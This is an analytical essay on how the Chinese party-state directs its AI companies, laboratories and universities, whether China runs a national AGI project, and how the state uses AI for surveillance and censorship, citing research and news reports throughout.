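Selling access leaves the weights with the developer, which may be one reason the draft exempts it. Access sales are also the easiest business for Beijing to interrupt later. The ministry justified the controls on security grounds, such as keeping AI that writes and alters malicious software from hostile groups. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, connects this concern to Chinese alarm over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. The controls also have a commercial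 motive. Cui Fan, a trade professor whom Global Times interviewed, wants to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered for

The draft immediately required companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the proposed list. The requirement has applied since 16 October and covers exports already under way. Companies must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. Each company has to judge for itself whether its technology is covered.

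Registration is also required when the owner or actual controller of a technology located in China becomes a foreign entity. A future company like Manus would therefore have to notify the ministry before selling itself to a foreign buyer, and perhaps before moving its parent company to Singapore.

Six days later, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). The only source for this news is therefore one state-linked account. That account then publicised calls from foreign users for other Chinese developers to do the same.

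The word "obtained" is odd, because the announcement mentions only registration, not approval. The account may have used the word loosely, or the ministry may already be treating registration as permission. In the second case, a company that registered and heard nothing back might not be free to proceed.

Public comments closed on 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have followed by early December 2026, which would leave the temporary registration rule in force and the licences and bans still only proposals. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the flow of models but isn't doing so. The automatic licence fits that reading. It puts almost no burden on developers today, but it gets them used to applying, and officials could later stop granting it automatically.

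Beijing's post contrasted the plan with American policy, including the Biden administration's AI diffusion framework of January 2025. But that framework, like the plan, used a threshold of 10^26 operations and exempted openly published weights. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

### What happened to Ant and Alibaba

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, controlled more than half the votes at its payments and lending offshoot, Ant Group. In late October 2020 he gave a speech in Shanghai accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ant was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest share offering in history. Regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the offering the next day. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed officials, reported that Xi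 Jinping had made the decision himself.

In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. The central bank made Ant reorganise as a financial holding company under its supervision. Ma largely disappeared from public view. In January 2023 Ant announced that he was giving up control, reducing his share of the votes from about 53% to about 6%. Six months later Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at around $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its value before the cancelled offering.

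No state shareholder had ever outvoted Ma. He held the kind of majority that protects Liang at DeepSeek, but it did not help him once the regulators turned against him.

Regulators had grounds to act. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have carried nearly all the losses. Many governments would have wanted to stop that. The timing is harder to explain as ordinary supervision, since regulators had already approved the offering and reversed course within days of the speech.

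The campaign was expensive for China too. Alibaba's New York shares lost about 80% of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. Rising interest rates, pandemic lockdowns and American threats to delist Chinese companies account for part of that, but investors had also learned that a political decision could suddenly end a company's plans. The government later tried to repair the damage. Xi invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, and a week later Alibaba pledged at least 380 billion yuan for cloud computing and AI over three years. A law promising private companies fairer treatment took effect that May.

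The Ant case shows that the party-state can break a private company and its founder. The reconciliation suggests that doing so repeatedly would harm the companies Beijing now relies on to compete in AI.

### Where direction fails

The agencies that direct AI companies want different things. The internet regulator's main concern is political content, while the planning, science and industry ministries want strong companies. In April 2023 the internet regulator, acting alone, published draft generative AI rules that would have required developers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After objections from industry and academics, the final version required developers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted research that never reached the public. By then the planning agency and the science and industry ministries had joined as co-issuers.

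Companies seem to have won similar changes in the export controls. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* notes that industry figures had reportedly warned regulators that tighter rules could slow innovation and make Chinese developers lose foreign users. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who joined the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that some of the AI controls changed after the first draft and that the published version reflects many of the companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian is a state-linked account with an interest in making the government look receptive, but the published text supports what the lawyers said.

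In August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected basic models to be released freely, frontier models to face a security review and the most sensitive models to stay in China. The October draft keeps the top tier but gives open-source releases an automatic licence, which is much milder than a review. Cheung and Wang also argue that Beijing has a reason to limit restrictions on open releases, because China is short of compute and open weights partly make up for that, for instance by giving domestic chipmakers a model to optimise their products for.

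Local governments further complicate the state's direction of AI companies by competing for them. They want jobs, tax revenue and achievements to show their superiors. In March 2025 Beijing's city government publicly promoted Manus and announced that an earlier product from its makers had completed registration. Within months the company had cut most of its staff in China and moved to Singapore. The city had few ways to keep a company that was determined to leave, and the central government acted only after Meta had bought it.

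Sometimes an instruction fails because the company cannot carry it out. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while trying to use Huawei's for running the model. Officials apparently accepted this, since insisting would have held back the country's most admired AI company.

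MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, also notes that industry has sometimes resisted "national security diktats". Much of this resistance is probably quiet. A company can comply slowly, send its less able staff or overstate its progress without any of this appearing in a public record.

### Arms of the state, or companies that bargain?

American officials who favour strict controls often treat Chinese AI companies as arms of the state. Their best argument is that in a serious dispute, the state could use every power described above against a founder, and no independent court would stop an agency that went too far. A rational founder anticipates this and complies early, so the state rarely has to give a formal order. On this view, the scarcity of formal orders in recent years reflects effective control.

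Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that ownership is a poor guide to how Chinese companies behave, because large private and state firms both prosper by staying close to the party-state. But a company close to officials can also lobby them, win exemptions and set one ministry against another.

Angela Zhang's *High Wire* (2024), a study of how China regulates its technology companies, is closer to the bargaining view. She describes regulation that swings between long periods of leniency and sudden crackdowns, partly because lower-level officials wait for signals from the top. Companies therefore have real freedom most of the time but cannot know when it will end. The campaign against Ant fits this pattern well.

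The two views lead to different predictions only for some kinds of request. If the commerce ministry wanted Moonshot to stop publishing its weights, the harm would be visible, Moonshot could complain to the industry ministry and its local government, and other developers would join the complaint. The October draft suggests that companies can win concessions in such disputes. If the Ministry of State Security asked Moonshot for the conversations of fifty named users, complying would be almost no burden, Moonshot would have no ally in another ministry, and the law would forbid it to tell anyone, so it would be surprising if the company refused.

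A request for the weights of an unreleased frontier model falls between these cases. Handing over a copy costs little and is easy to keep secret, which favours the state. But a copy loses value within months unless the people who trained it keep improving it, so officials who want their willing help have reason to bargain. Developers would have less bargaining power if a model could do most of their work, because the state could then take the model and depend much less on them.

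## Do state laboratories and universities amount to a government AGI project?

The party-state would have less need to bargain with DeepSeek or Moonshot if its own laboratories could build models as good as theirs. Since 2018 the central government and several cities have founded AI laboratories, and in 2021 some of these were among the leaders in China. Private companies have since overtaken all of them in general-purpose models.

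### The public laboratories

| Institution | Main funders | Who chooses its head | Best-known systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), 2018 | Beijing's city government and the science ministry | A governing council | Wudao 2.0 |
| Beijing Institute for General AI (BIGAI), 2020 | Beijing's city government and the science ministry | Probably its government backers | TongTong, a simulated child |
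| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2020 | Shanghai's city government | Probably the city | InternLM and Intern-S1 |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen, 2018 | Guangdong province and Shenzhen | Probably the province and the city | Pangu-α, with Huawei |
| Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), 1956 | The central government, through the academy | The academy's leaders | Zidong Taichu, with Huawei |
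| Tsinghua University, Beijing | The education ministry, research grants and its own income | The central party leadership | GLM-130B, with Zhipu |

Each "probably" is an inference from who founded the laboratory.

BAAI was once ahead of China's start-ups. In June 2021 it announced Wudao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) judged the two models comparable in *China's Advanced AI Research*, a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Zhipu, led Wudao 2.0's development. Yang Zhilin, who contributed to it, later founded Moonshot. BAAI now concentrates on tools for other developers, such as models for searching text and software that lets a model run on chips from several Chinese makers.

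Shanghai AI Laboratory still releases large models, but it has come to rely on models from private companies. Its Intern-S1, a model for scientific work released in July 2025, combines the laboratory's own image-reading component with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that the laboratory trained further on scientific data. The laboratory reported that Intern-S1 beat other open models on several science tests. Its director since 2024, Zhou Bowen, used to run AI research at the online retailer JD.com. Kyle Chan's newsletter High Capacity, summarising a RAND report, lists basic research, industry standards and training people as the main contributions of such laboratories.

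Peng Cheng Laboratory has often supplied the computer while its partners supplied much of the model. It built the Cloud Brain II computer with Huawei, then used it to train the 200-billion-parameter Pangu-α model with Huawei and Peking University. It also worked with Baidu on a 260-billion-parameter model. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, has doubted that conventional methods will lead to general AI, and by 2022 he was moving towards brain-inspired designs.

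Tang's group at Tsinghua trained GLM-130B with Zhipu in 2022, and the company has developed the GLM series ever since. The university kept a small shareholding, but Zhipu owns the models that now compete with American ones.

BIGAI is harder to compare with private firms because it is taking a different approach to AGI. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020. He thinks an AI system should learn many tasks from little data by acting in a real or simulated environment. TongTong, which BIGAI presented in January 2024, is a virtual toddler that sets itself small tasks, such as wiping up spilt milk. It doesn't rival DeepSeek's models on coding or mathematics tests, and no one has shown that Zhu's approach leads to AGI faster.

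None of the five laboratories has a model among the best Chinese systems in the rankings developers usually cite. If officials wanted a frontier model today, they would have to get it from a company.

### The Wuhan project

Some analysts think those rankings leave out the most important work. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) argues that China is testing another route to AGI in Wuhan, and that this route could matter far more than DeepSeek's early models.

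The project has two parts. In May 2021 CASIA, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI" to spread AI through the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. CASIA's Zidong Taichu model runs at the zone's AI computing centre. In November 2022 Peking University opened an institute in the same zone with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of up to millions of artificial people where officials could test policies. Zhu released version 1.0 in October 2024 and said its uses would include monitoring how people move around a city. The developers hope the AI will become more general as it learns from the city it helps to run.

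The available computing power makes a breakthrough in Wuhan seem unlikely, at least by conventional training. The AI computing centre reached 400 petaflops in September 2024 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That year the start-up DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, rated at about 2,000 petaflops in total. If both figures use the same number format, the centre had about a fifth of the computing power of DeepSeek's cluster, and it was also serving some 300 companies. Wuhan as a whole expected to have 75 times as much computing power as the centre in 2025, but spread over many sites and customers.

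Hannas and colleagues reply that a system that learns from its surroundings may not need so much compute. That is possible, but most of their evidence is the developers' own descriptions. They also treat a January 2025 funding call from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, as confirming that the state backs the simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation requests realistic simulations of physical environments but doesn't mention Wuhan or society. The Wuhan project is good evidence that officials will fund unusual approaches to AGI and want AI to help them govern, but much weaker evidence that they are close to AGI.

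### How the state steers universities

Every public university in China has a party secretary as well as a president, and the secretary is more powerful. The Higher Education Law places the president's work under the leadership of the university's party committee. At about 30 leading universities, including Tsinghua, the central party leadership chooses both.

This gives the party a veto over senior appointments and foreign partnerships. A veto is a clumsy way to choose research ideas, so officials rely more on money and status. The science ministry grants some university groups the title of national laboratory or key laboratory, which brings steady funding and can be withdrawn. Companies can hold similar titles. Baidu, for example, leads a national engineering laboratory for deep learning that announced plans in 2017 for a general AI research platform.

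Funders steer research by choosing which topics to support. The science foundation's 2025 guide invited proposals for "humanlike cognitive learning frameworks", and a professor who needs money has a reason to describe existing work in those terms. The government also influences what students study. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how a programme to build world-class universities has tilted student quotas and funding towards computing, engineering and materials science.

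The state has closer control over seven universities that specialise in military technology, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. They include Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology. They answer to the industry ministry rather than the defence ministry, but the industry ministry's defence-industry agency manages much of the country's weapons research. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated in 2019 that nearly a third of their graduates who found jobs went into the defence sector. The universities also do contract work for the army, train many engineers and publish heavily on drones, guidance and computer vision, but none has produced a leading general-purpose model.

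The state has the least power to steer researchers when they want to leave for a company. Tsinghua couldn't have matched the pay, shares and compute that Zhipu could offer, and Beijing's leaders wanted such companies to exist. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Ben Murphy of CSET notes that state institutions produce a larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that Chinese firms struggle to put these breakthroughs to use. The plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, therefore promises companies more say in national research decisions and gives leading firms more freedom to choose their methods and partners on state-funded projects. A government that meant its own laboratories to build AGI would probably not be giving companies more authority over research.

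### The case that AGI is a central aim

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the fullest case that China has a state AGI programme. Written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, the paper traces the goal through eight years of plans and speeches. The 2017 AI plan listed "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research topics. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, that scientists should explore AI's uncharted frontiers. Beijing's city government helped set up BIGAI in 2020, and in 2023 it published measures to pool compute, build training datasets and explore "new paths" towards AGI. Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025.

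In Johnson's view, the national government then made this local work part of its economic planning. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called AI+ to put AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and foreign cooperation. Johnson argues that wide use of AI brings in money and political support for developing better models, which in turn give companies and officials more to use.

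Johnson's paper omits one of the best pieces of evidence for this case. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the phrase Chinese writers use for AGI.

The phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system with many uses rather than one that matches human abilities. Hannas and colleagues preferred the translation "general AI" in 2022 for this reason, although they were worried about China's progress. Some of the local programmes fit the weaker meaning better. Johnson cites contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui as steps towards AGI, but they are officially called competitions in *applying* general AI.

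The 2018 speech is even weaker evidence because, as Johnson acknowledges, Xi did not use the phrase. And if spreading AI through factories counts as part of an AGI strategy, almost any support for AI would confirm Johnson's claim. A better test is what officials do when pursuing AGI conflicts with spreading AI through factories.

### The case that spreading AI comes first

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Brookings Institution researcher Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. Chan thinks they want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care and public services. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke made a similar argument in The Wire China in 2025. They found that most of the influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and they saw no sign of major investment in a project like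 the Manhattan Project. Singer and Sheehan, writing before the August plan, called AI+ a "policy meme", a slogan that helps officials and companies raise money for whatever they think the leadership wants.

The published AI+ plan is more concrete than that, but its headline targets are for adoption. It aims for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted new AI devices and agents by 2027, rising to 90% by 2030. It sets no target for how capable the best Chinese model should be.

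The five-year plan of March 2026 contains evidence for both views. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina's collection, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The plan also commits to "explore" paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But a forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that this commitment takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, does not mention AGI.

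The five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign technology controls, with semiconductors as a main focus. Chan says that China does have a programme like the Manhattan Project, but that its purpose is to make chips rather than AGI.

Some leaders of Chinese AI companies do want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder has said so, and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, on building an AI "brain" that learns from its actions in the world. The dispute is about whether the state shares these ambitions and is organising the country around them.

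### The computing grid

In June 2026 the government appeared to be planning enough computing infrastructure to support a national AGI project. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on linked data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips, and government bonds and state funds would supply most of the money. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said talks were at an early stage.

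Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) replied that officials had announced the same figure in January 2025 as a forecast of total investment. The figure works out to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were on course to spend $760 billion in 2026. Chinese data centres are cheaper to build, so the gap in computing power may be smaller than the gap in spending.

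The official figure then doubled. At the end of July the state planning agency forecast 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The agency expected most of it to come from enterprises, which in China include state-owned companies as well as private ones. In June its spokesperson had said that market forces would play a decisive role, according to Zhang's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). These statements are hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account of a plan funded mainly by government debt. The agency may be counting more projects, or the plan may have changed.

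The grid's purpose matters more than its cost. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, also in the DigiChina collection, explains that it is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Local governments built many such centres to meet targets, without enough customers or power. Such a network is useful for answering chatbot queries or running a hospital's software, but much less useful for training a frontier model, because the chips must exchange results constantly and long distances slow that exchange.

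The five-year plan also includes work on "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would suit training frontier models. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, the computer maker Sugon showed the Dawning 8000, the first domestically made cluster designed for 100,000 AI processors, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). The government could use such a machine for a national project or rent it to many companies, and its statements so far suggest it will rent it out.

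### Turning away Nvidia's chips

Chip policy is the best test of the state's priorities, because buying foreign chips would speed up frontier research but slow the growth of China's own chip industry.

Officials have repeatedly favoured the domestic chip industry. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. Both reports cited unnamed sources. Washington later agreed to let Nvidia sell China its more powerful H200, but Bloomberg found that shipments had still not begun in June 2026. It took this as a sign that Beijing was growing more confident in local hardware.

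The state combines this pressure with incentives. Charles Sun, another DigiChina contributor, describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies that reportedly halve electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips partly because public-sector customers had come to expect it. Chinese chips made up about 41% of the domestic AI chip market in 2025, according to a figure Chan cites, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90% before 2023.

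This policy slows AI developers down. DeepSeek, for example, lost time in failed attempts to train on Huawei chips. If Xi expected AGI within two or three years and thought that the first country to build it would dominate the others, keeping better chips from his best laboratories would be an enormous risk.

There are other explanations. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its chips, and a government planning to depend on AGI might refuse to run it on an adversary's hardware. Xi may also expect the race to last a decade, in which case a domestic chip industry would be worth a few years of slower progress. Both explanations still imply that Beijing is willing to wait, contrary to what people who fear a Chinese crash programme assume.

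### Rivalry among the companies

A national project would also need developers to cooperate, but at present they compete fiercely. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes how ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and how Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. In 2026 DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4 Pro by 75%. Companies also offer millions to hire away each other's researchers.

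Local governments add to the duplication. More than 30 provincial-level governments back AI companies, sometimes in each other's territory, and Anhui's plan cites competition with other regions as a reason to invest. Central officials could stop some of this duplication if they wanted a single effort. Yu quotes an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", which suggests that officials prefer competition.

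Rivalry doesn't rule out state direction. Beijing let dozens of electric-car makers compete while subsidising all of them, and a few became world leaders. Rivalry does mean that China has no single AGI project at the moment. The public laboratories, university grants, local programmes and private companies are all part of one industrial policy, but they have no common director, budget or model.

### The merger in AI 2027

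*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives an almost month-by-month account of one way this could change.

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader. China's leader has put off a big push on AI, but decides that the country is losing. He begins to nationalise AI research by first making companies share information. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and pool their methods, data and compute. Many eventually move to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station on the east coast. The collective soon uses nearly half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. When this isn't enough, Chinese spies steal the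 weights of the leading American model in early 2027.

The scenario was about right on the size of the gap, but the merger has not visibly begun.

| Sign of a merger | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials order companies to share unpublished methods or weights | No public report of such an order |
| Leading researchers move to one organisation or guarded site | No sign; officials restrict some travel, but companies still poach each other's staff |
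| Most new AI chips go to one developer | No sign; chipmakers supply many competing customers |
| One developer gets a cluster far larger than its rivals' | Domestic hardware on this scale exists, but no national project is known to have it |
| The best laboratories stop publishing weights | Not so far; the October draft on exports would give officials a way to restrict publication |
| The state takes voting control of a leading developer | No; Liang's share of DeepSeek's votes rose slightly in the autumn |
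| Leaders announce a director, budget or deadline for AGI | No; the five-year plan promises only to "explore" |

Laboratory leaders at the July conference reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). They might not have told foreign visitors about such pressure, but they have continued to release weights since.

Openness also makes the first step of the merger less necessary, because Chinese companies already learn a great deal from each other's papers and weights without an order from Beijing. Chan notes, for example, that Z.ai and other laboratories have adopted DeepSeek's method for reducing the cost of processing long texts. A forced merger would add the companies' unpublished work and, more importantly, their chips.

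The state could secretly run a team of a hundred people, and perhaps hold a copy of a company's weights, but a frontier training programme would be much harder to hide. If one project took most of the country's new chips, Alibaba and Tencent would run short and have to explain why to their shareholders. Well-known researchers would also stop publishing and stop changing jobs. Chip deliveries are therefore probably the most useful sign to watch.

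A real merger might not involve the state laboratories much. In the chip programme, Huawei coordinates the factories and equipment makers while the government supplies money and pressure. If Beijing treated AGI as equally urgent, it would probably choose a company to lead the work again, since the companies have the best models and the people who know how to improve them.

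## How does the Chinese state use AI to watch and censor, and what would a stronger system add?

By 2017, police in Xinjiang, a region in the far west, were using a computer platform to pick out people for investigation and detention, and much of what it did was technically simple. Surveillance in China has never depended on AGI or a single national project, but language models now let officials automate work that simple rules handle badly, such as judging what a message means.

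### The Xinjiang platform

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. The authorities began mass detentions there in late 2016 and, by credible estimates, held up to a million people in "political education" camps. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform gave the police lists of people to investigate.

The most detailed account of the platform is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used to communicate with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app.

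The platform gathered data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials also entered data by hand. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials on regular visits to people's homes, where they recorded details as small as a resident's exact height or the colour of a car. The platform linked these records to each person's national identity number.

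Much of the behaviour the app flagged was legal. It listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the programs people use to get around China's internet controls. Officers also had instructions to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided their own front door or had a relative with a new phone number.

A leaked police bulletin from June 2017, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019, records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in about a week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two in three of those flagged. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that officials put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they could not yet deal with. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication",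 but specialists who examined them for ICIJ judged them authentic.

Accounts differ on how much AI the platform used. James Mulvenon, one of those specialists, described it as a machine-learning system that replaced human judgement. Human Rights Watch found that the app used mostly simple rules, such as one to investigate a driver whose car was registered to someone else. An ordinary database could apply these rules, which would have produced very long lists of suspects. Human Rights Watch could not inspect the central system, which may have done more.

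A shortage of staff therefore limited the campaign more than its software did. One official complained that colleagues had worked on the platform's alerts until their eyes were "tired and reddened". Few Chinese provinces could spare that many people to watch their residents so closely.

### Language models in policing and censorship

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), looked for newer uses of AI in procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. It found that police, courts and prisons were all adopting AI. iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, is a major supplier of their language-model systems. The central government wants courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences as well as to draft paperwork, which could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal. Procurement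 documents are good evidence of what officials want to buy but don't show how well the systems work.

The government is also paying for models that read Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring communication in those languages. Most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, don't handle these languages well enough for that, because there are too few customers to justify the cost of improving them.

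Online censorship is more advanced. Chinese law makes internet companies remove banned material from their own services, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI tools for this to smaller firms. These tools can delete a post within seconds. But after reading more than 100 advertisements for censorship jobs, Ryan and colleagues concluded that companies still need people to make the cultural and political judgements that software gets wrong.

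A leak in March 2025 suggested how language models might take over those judgements. TechCrunch reported on an unsecured database, on a Baidu server, that held 133,000 examples of Chinese writing for a language model to assess. They included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers extorting money from business owners. The model's instructions were to look for sensitive content about politics, social life and the military, including political satire that used historical analogies. A list of banned words would miss most such satire. Nobody has established who built the system.

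OpenAI has found several Chinese security projects by watching how people use ChatGPT. In February 2025 it banned accounts that had worked on a tool for finding protests against China on foreign social media. That October it described a user who wanted to plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who regularly used ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against the government's critics (CyberScoop). The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics. In one operation, people posing as US immigration officials warned a dissident in America that their statements had broken the law, according to Taiwan News. Other operations used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents to social media companies (MLex, *OpenAI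 says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM*, 2026).

OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). But the evidence comes from a single account, and officials writing to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. ChatGPT did mostly clerical work. The operations themselves took a lot of human work, which a more capable model might do.

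### Does surveillance AI reduce unrest?

Police may buy equipment that doesn't work, so purchases alone can't show that AI strengthens political control. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition does. The study combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of the contracts were between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

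They first asked whether unrest leads police to buy more. Simply comparing cities could mislead, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a bigger police budget, so they also used the weather. When there is unrest somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city join in, but it has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy three months later. If purchases are still higher after weather that made unrest more likely, the unrest is probably the reason.

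An increase of one standard deviation in unrest (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) led police purchases to rise by 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter, or by 0.35 to 0.38 in estimates that used the weather. By the paper's summary figures, the lower estimate means that about 18 more incidents led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, they hired fewer new officers, and more of those they hired had desk jobs.

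Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the technology reduces unrest. Because police buy most where they expect trouble, the study compared how places with more and less police facial recognition responded to the same weather that favors protest. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. Facial recognition combined with cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone had no clear effect. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, so the result is unlikely to come from well-run cities buying more technology.

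This is good evidence, but the estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In two of the paper's four versions, it is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. The unrest data come from news reports, so surveillance that discouraged people from talking to journalists could look like surveillance that prevented protests. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors usually leave local unrest alone, and found similar results for protests, demands and threats.

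The companies gained too. Within two years of a first police contract in a restive area, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 49%. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. The increase was larger than for firms whose first contract in such an area came from another public body, although in one of six versions of the analysis the difference could have been due to chance. Police contracts roughly tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, and they acknowledge that most of the new products were small advances.

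Beraja and colleagues argue that companies with police contracts write more software partly because the contracts give them valuable data. Cheng and Lim (2025) dispute this in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*. They studied contracts and regulations and found that the government tightly restricts what suppliers may do with its data, so companies often use public, synthetic or proprietary data instead. However, Beraja and colleagues found that firms with police contracts also wrote more software for managing large amounts of data, which suggests they were handling more of it. Even if Cheng and Lim are right, the money and experience from a contract could explain much of the extra software.

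Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. The political scientist Xu Xu studied an earlier police computer network in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). Counties that adopted it arrested more political activists and spent less on public services. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone fairly content when it doesn't know who its opponents are. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

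Both studies use data from before ChatGPT. Police can use facial recognition to identify who was in a square, but not to learn what those people were planning or why.

### How censorship gets into a model

Chinese developers can censor a chatbot at three stages. They can remove banned material from its training data, so that it learns less about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. They can then train the model further on examples of approved answers and refusals. Finally, they can add a filter, a separate program that checks questions and answers while people use the chatbot. In January 2025, some users of DeepSeek's app saw an answer about Tiananmen appear and then vanish, probably because a filter removed it.

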